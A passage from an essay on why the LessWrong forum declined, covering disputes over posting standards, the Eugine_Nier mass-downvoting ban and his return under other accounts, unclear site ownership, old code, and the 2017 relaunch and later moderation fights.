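A forum doesn't necessarily need new ideas to stay busy, either. *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* pointed to Hacker News, a site for sharing links about technology, where people often repeat the same arguments. This annoys the older members, but each new generation may need to work things out for itself. LessWrong's regulars preferred to send newcomers to the Sequences, which saved the regulars from repeating themselves but left newcomers with less to do.

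### The case for high standards

The Putanumonit blogger wrote in Salamon's thread that posting on LessWrong had been intimidating, but that this was not necessarily bad because it meant "almost every post was gold". The blogger's own posts would not have suited the old LessWrong, because they were often about basketball statistics or Pokémon, had plenty of pictures and lacked long lists of citations.

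When someone suggested on *LessWrong 2.0* that demands for rigour and fully developed ideas had driven good writers away, a former top-ten contributor replied that they had been one of those writers and had left because quality was falling. They argued that people want to spend time on a site because of what they can read there, and that freedom to post has little to do with it. Yudkowsky had attracted a following on Overcoming Bias when ordinary readers could not post at all, and Alexander was doing the same on Slate Star Codex. The contributor proposed closing Discussion and having editors choose a single excellent post each week. Lumifer objected that the early site could be selective because it already had excellent posts, and that stricter selection would not produce them.

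The same disagreement had come up in 2014, over a proposal to abolish Open Threads and let people post a couple of sentences in Discussion. Viliam Bur predicted that if two-sentence posts filled the page, nobody would write anything decent there. Someone pointed out that posts from the middle of May were still on the first page, so short posts were unlikely to bury good articles. Viliam's concern made more sense for the site in 2011, when it was busier.

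Some respondents to the 2016 survey complained of too little rigour, but those who had commented as well as read were more likely than others to object that standards were too high. Readers benefit from high standards without doing the extra work of meeting them.

### High standards or unclear ones

Posting standards can discourage writers by being too high or by being unclear, and the remedies are different. If LessWrong's standards were too high, experienced writers who understood them would have held back too, and the site would have had to lower them. If the standards were unclear, newcomers and occasional writers should have been discouraged most, and publishing the rules might have helped even if they stayed strict. Morendil was willing to return if LessWrong adopted an explicit editorial policy and put people in charge of enforcing it. The Putanumonit blogger thought almost any level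 of strictness could work as long as everyone knew what it was.

The best evidence that the standards were confusing is that two of the site's most experienced writers disagreed about them. According to *What is the Main/Discussion distinction, and what should it be?*, Alexander said in early 2013 that writing for LessWrong had become a chore. He believed that a post had to avoid politics, contain little humour, be unmistakably about rationality, give careful references and leave no gaps in its reasoning. Kaj Sotala agreed about politics but disputed the rest. Editors had promoted rough sketches of his that had no references and an unclear connection to rationality.

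If Sotala was right, Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular authors, was trying to meet requirements that the editors did not impose. But Alexander may have been describing what it took to satisfy commenters, who could still harshly criticize a rough sketch that the editors had promoted.

Separating the two explanations would require monthly counts of posts in each section, broken down by how long the posters had been members. The 2014 charts cannot show whether ideas moved from Main to the Open Thread, or whether newcomers gave up sooner than veterans. They also do not count drafts that people saved but never published, like John_Maxwell_IV's, which would come closer to measuring discouragement itself.

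## Weak moderation, unclear ownership and old software

Some members lost hundreds of karma points because one person had decided they did not belong on LessWrong. Authors could not infer from these downvotes, as they could from ordinary ones, that somebody disliked a particular piece.

A new user called Ander described being mass-downvoted in *Downvote stalkers*, posted at the start of July 2014. Ander had read the thread about the decline of discussion a few weeks earlier, hoped it was wrong, and started writing an article to help. Ander then logged in and found about half their karma gone. Everything they had posted seemed to have received a downvote, apparently because they had mentioned evidence for global warming. This made Ander feel much less like contributing, and they suggested that mass downvoting was helping to cause the decline. People at LessWrong meetings had told Ander that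 they used to post a lot, but after someone mass-downvoted them they commented only on Scott Alexander's blog. Ander admitted that these anecdotes were very weak evidence.

### Mass downvoting and the ban

The site's developers had already identified the person responsible. In June 2014, Kaj_Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?* published a message from a programmer at Trike Apps, the company that maintained the site's code. A user had asked Trike to look into retaliatory downvoting, and the programmer found that one account had downvoted more than half of that user's comments, hundreds in all. The next-largest downvoter's total was minus 15.

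LessWrong let members cast four downvotes for every point of karma they had, so a user did not have to be especially prominent to cast hundreds of downvotes. A commenter calculated that someone who earned ten points a month could cast 480 after a year.

Sotala (2014), in *[moderator action] Eugine_Nier is now banned for mass downvote harassment*, named the account as Eugine_Nier and permanently banned it on 3 July. Eugine_Nier had targeted at least eight members with mass downvotes. When Sotala asked for an explanation, Eugine_Nier replied that the karma system was failing to keep out weak material and that he was "weeding" out users who were not rational enough.

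Eugine_Nier's defence resembles Yudkowsky's 2009 advice that all users should protect the site by downvoting more freely. But Yudkowsky meant them to judge comments, while Eugine_Nier was judging people. Sotala suggested telling the two apart by asking whether you would still downvote a comment if you didn't know who had written it. He also argued that no user had the right to decide alone who should leave.

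Several members objected to the ban. Eugine_Nier had broken no explicit rule about voting, and some thought he wrote good comments. They would have taken away his ability to downvote but let him keep posting. Someone guessed that he had earned most of his karma by posting quotations, but another member counted and found that only 20 of his 108 best-scoring comments came from the quotation threads. A higher karma requirement for voting would therefore not have stopped him.

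The ban did the opposite of what the objectors wanted, stopping Eugine_Nier from posting but not from voting. His targets kept losing karma, and Trike did not fix this until 24 July.

He then came back under other names. In *PSA Eugine Nier evading ban*, an ordinary user warned about an account called Azathoth123 and asked a moderator to investigate. Moderators eventually attributed at least seven later accounts to him.

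In Anna Salamon's 2016 thread, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, a former moderator explained why banning these accounts achieved so little. Moderators could delete a comment or ban a user, but they could not reverse a banned account's votes. They also could not see accounts that never commented and existed only to upvote their owner's active ones. Those upvotes quickly gave each new account enough karma to start downvoting. By the time a moderator banned an account, it had done its damage, and its owner could make another in about ten seconds. The former moderator had wanted a copy of the voting records with the names replaced by random labels, so that moderators could agree that an account was cheating before they learned whose it was.

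### How much damage it did

Mass downvoting started early enough to have contributed to the beginning of the decline. One suspected case that a member listed in the ban thread dates from January 2012, three months before pageviews peaked. In November 2012, 19 months before the ban, Happy Camel (2012) filed a bug report, *Prevent retributive serial downvoting*, asking for some protection against it.

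It is harder to show that many people left because of the downvoting. One of the targets was more than 80 per cent confident that it had driven away "at least a few people". Another had been visiting and posting less, but couldn't say how much of this was due to the downvoting, which had begun at about the time people were saying that posts were getting worse. A third had almost stopped posting by the time Eugine_Nier was banned, and doubted that she would return. She had disliked his manner as well as his votes, and preferred the friendlier tone of Facebook.

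These people all understood what was happening to them. A commenter in the ban thread worried more about newcomers, who might think the whole community disliked them and leave without saying anything, so that nobody could count them. Sotala also found that a member other than Eugine_Nier had cast a net 1,625 downvotes against a single user, and let that member off with a warning.

After the ban, pageviews kept falling at about the same yearly rate through 2015. But Eugine_Nier soon returned, so the traffic is weak evidence of how the site would have done without him. By about 2016, a commenter in *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin* thought mass voting had contributed to the decline but was "not the only cause", and wanted to turn off downvotes altogether if nobody could undo the mass voting. Another replied that LessWrong no longer had enough activity to need downvotes.

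### Nobody in charge

Trike's programmers could easily find out who had cast which votes, but they considered the response "a community problem, not a technical one" and left it to the moderators. Sotala could ban people, but he was a moderator only because somebody had given moderator powers to the ten users with the most karma. He had been told to deal with spam. He did not think he had the authority to punish a member without asking the community first, and he admitted to putting off the second message to Eugine_Nier because starting a conflict made him uncomfortable.

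Yudkowsky did have the authority. In *Downvote stalkers*, one of the targets said that a programmer could fix the problem in a day or two and that nothing had happened because Yudkowsky didn't care. Someone else thought it more likely that he was busy and that nobody felt comfortable acting without his approval. A third person replied that he should then have delegated the job. In the only comment on Happy Camel's bug report, from June 2013, someone asked Yudkowsky whether he had a preferred way of dealing with the problem, which fits the second explanation.

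The effect on the site was the same whether Yudkowsky was indifferent or just busy. One member had posted nothing for over a month and said a major reason was realising that Yudkowsky no longer cared about LessWrong. The member had hopes for a new forum for effective altruists.

Lumifer said in a comment, which Vaniver quoted in *LessWrong 2.0* in December 2015, that the people who controlled the site were running it "in pure maintenance mode" and that its features had not changed in ages. Almost a year later, Alexandros still did not know who owned LessWrong or who its moderators were. He thought Yudkowsky probably owned it, but the top of the page showed three organisations' logos.

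Alexandros wanted a "benevolent dictator for life" (BDFL), programmers' term for the person with the final say over a shared project. Salamon nominated Vaniver, who already had an administrator's technical powers but who, she suspected, had been deferring to people who spent little time on the site. Many commenters seconded the nomination, then one asked who was entitled to appoint him. Salamon could only offer to find the people at MIRI and Trike who might be able to hand over control.

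LessWrong had grown quickly under much the same arrangement, so unclear ownership probably did not start the decline. It better explains why a problem that someone formally reported in 2012 still affected the site in 2016.

### The code

LessWrong was open-source, so in principle any member with the skills could have fixed it. One who tried described the attempt in Salamon's thread. Getting a copy of the site to run was difficult, setting up accounts to test it was "a huge pain", and the code had almost no comments. After four to six hours the volunteer, who was fluent in the programming language, was making progress but still did not understand enough to make the change. They estimated that a first trivial contribution would take another 10 to 15 hours, and gave up.

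The change they had in mind was a page where administrators could see who had voted on a comment. Moderators had needed this for years.

The difficulty came partly from the site's code, which its developers had adapted from Reddit's. Reddit's programmers had designed the code to run fast for a huge audience, even though this made it harder to read and change. Volunteers had to learn a complicated system that they would probably never use again, and they could not be sure that anyone would accept their work. In 2015, Nick Tarleton, a member, called it "incredibly anti-motivating" that nobody knew how the site's managers decided on changes, or even who decided.

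Members disagreed about whether money would have helped. One said the site had always lacked people willing to do the work, not money to pay them. Another replied that if nobody will take a job, the pay is too low. The volunteer who had given up thought $10,000 to $20,000 would cover the most useful repairs, including tools against voting abuse. Someone else offered to rewrite the whole site in a year for about $100,000.

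The old software is a weak explanation for why readers left. The code was no better when traffic was growing, and many people moved to Slate Star Codex even though they found its comments harder to follow. The software's main effect was probably to keep moderators from dealing with abuse. But Trike's staff could easily look up votes, so the moderators also lacked someone with the time and authority to use that information.

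### Newcomers who had not read the Sequences

Some members thought the moderators should have been stricter with ordinary newcomers too. A commenter in Salamon's thread said that LessWrong first attracted people who wanted to learn rationality, because it then contained little besides the Sequences. Later, many people arrived who had not read the Sequences and only wanted to debate philosophy, and the commenter said the site did "essentially nothing" about this. The commenter no longer found the discussions rewarding and had almost stopped taking part.

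Another member agreed, saying that because regulars accepted the same basic ideas, they could tell anyone who asked "But what if nothing is real?" to read the Sequences instead of starting from the beginning each time. This "saved a lot of trouble". The member remembered a few original objections to the basics, but said that most objections were uninformed and were answered in the Sequences.

A critic replied that people who followed this advice too often found their own objection already in the comments below the essay, unanswered. The critic said that regulars told people to "read the Sequences" without checking whether the essays addressed their point, and that this made LessWrong look like a cult. The critic wanted the community to treat the Sequences as a first draft and revise them.

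The discussion that followed, in a thread about how to save the site, showed why both sides were annoyed. It moved on to whether philosophers or scientists had solved more problems, and then to a long argument about free will, which Yudkowsky had covered in the Sequences. One side thought he had settled the question, while the other thought he had explained why people feel free without showing whether they are.

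The traffic record partly fits the complaint about newcomers. In the year before the April 2012 peak, visits rose much faster than pageviews, which would happen if many new arrivals read little. But brief visits from search engines would have had the same effect without disturbing the regulars. HPMOR was also bringing in people who became valued members, and testing whether newcomers had read the Sequences might have turned some of them away.

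Members accused LessWrong both of letting in too many people and of scaring contributors away. Both could be true, because the site relied mostly on votes for moderation. Votes can easily discourage a cautious newcomer who cares what others think, but they have much less effect on someone who enjoys an argument.

### Whether stricter moderation helps

In 2014 supporters of the ban quoted Yudkowsky's warning that online communities die when they are too passive to defend themselves. LessWrong's history fits parts of his argument. Moderators hesitated, some good contributors left, and critics accused the moderators of abusing their power when they finally acted, even though they had banned fewer than one account a year on average, not counting spammers.

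But moderation had been just as light while the site was growing. Members who remember those years fondly often value the blunt criticism and think it helped make the writing good. Vaniver once held a similar view, and in 2013 he objected to Yudkowsky's proposal to delete comments that discouraged contributors. He argued that people can learn to take criticism well.

The early site had some moderation, since readers downvoted freely and Yudkowsky deleted the post about Roko's basilisk. Still, it grew with harsh critics and few bans, so a forum can do well under those conditions. The harshness may not have helped, because Yudkowsky's essays and his novel were drawing readers at the same time.

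A commenter in Kaj_Sotala's thread called Slate Star Codex proof that a forum needs neither downvotes nor much moderation. Others answered that people went there for Alexander's articles, that the good comments were impossible to find among the bad ones, and that Alexander did ban people who broke his rules badly enough.

The argument resumed in August 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who had led the relaunch of LessWrong, banned the prolific critic Said Achmiz for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. Habryka objected that Achmiz, who had not mass-downvoted anyone, asked authors short, pointed questions that took perhaps five times as long to answer as to ask, then dismissed the answers.

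LessWrong was still active, but Habryka feared that if this style of criticism spread, fewer people would try out new ideas there and fewer would come to look for them, until the site was a "ghost town". Vaniver had described almost the same process ten years earlier, in 2015, though he was explaining what unclear rules had done to a site that was already losing users.

Achmiz's defenders also appealed to the site's history. One argued in 2026 that the relaunch had asked a scattered community to return to a single shared place, and that the moderators broke the promise of a shared place by expelling someone who had belonged since the early days. Authors who disliked Achmiz could already block him from their own posts. The defender asked whether it would have been better to leave the community scattered and turn the old site into an archive, but conceded that someone still using LessWrong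 could hardly say yes.

Both sides tried to establish which writers Achmiz had driven away, and had trouble even when they could ask the writers. Habryka had guessed that fights with Achmiz were part of why Benjamin Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, left. Hoffman (2025), in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, mainly blamed the moderators and low-value comments. In the emails he published with the post, he first said that an argument with Achmiz in 2018 might have finally made him leave. A correspondent then pointed out that he had written 21 more posts over the next two years, and he agreed that the argument could not have been the cause. Members who tried in 2014 or 2016 to explain why others had left several years earlier had even weaker evidence.

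### Attempts at repair

The attempts to revive LessWrong offer a partial test of these explanations. In 2015, Vaniver asked members to choose between rebuilding the site and archiving it. He thought new posts could stop at the end of December or on 5 March, the anniversary of the site's opening, provided there was somewhere else to send people. Instead, a post on 3 February 2016 announced "Upcoming LW Changes". The changes were evidently not enough, as pageviews kept falling until the autumn and members were still asking in November who was in charge.

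At the end of that month, Salamon asked people to return to the site, which still had the same code and moderators. Traffic rose only briefly afterward, which suggests that goodwill and a few returning writers could not revive LessWrong by themselves, though a month is a short trial.

A new version of LessWrong opened for public testing on 20 September 2017. Habryka recalls that members then voted to move to the new platform, with him as its head administrator, rather than close the site and keep it as an archive. Ruby, who later led the team that ran the site, described three people who worked closely together and checked with one another before any big moderation decision. The three belonged to Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka headed.

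Unlike Sotala and his colleagues, the new team controlled the code and could examine votes when they suspected mass downvoting or fake accounts. They also replaced Main and Discussion with personal blog posts and a front page, gave more weight to votes from members with high karma, and let established authors ban people from commenting on their posts.

The site survived. In 2025 Habryka feared that it would become a ghost town, which implies that he did not think it already was one, and dozens of people argued over the ban at length. It was no longer the abandoned site that Alexander had described in 2015, but this evidence does not show how far activity recovered. The daily traffic file ends in January 2017, more than eight months before the new site opened, so it provides a baseline but no figures for the new site to compare with it.

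Even a complete record of visits and posts would not show which change mattered most. People who blamed mass downvoting could credit the new checks on voting, those who blamed unclear ownership could credit Habryka's appointment, and those who blamed the posting rules could credit the end of Main and Discussion. All of them would have predicted a recovery, so a recovery would support each explanation about equally.

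The team could have separated the effects of moderation, ownership and software only by making one change at a time and waiting several months to see the result of each. That would have made little sense for a team trying to rescue a dying forum. It also may not have been possible, because the team needed control of the site before it could replace the code, and it needed the new code before its moderators could reliably stop someone like Eugine_Nier.
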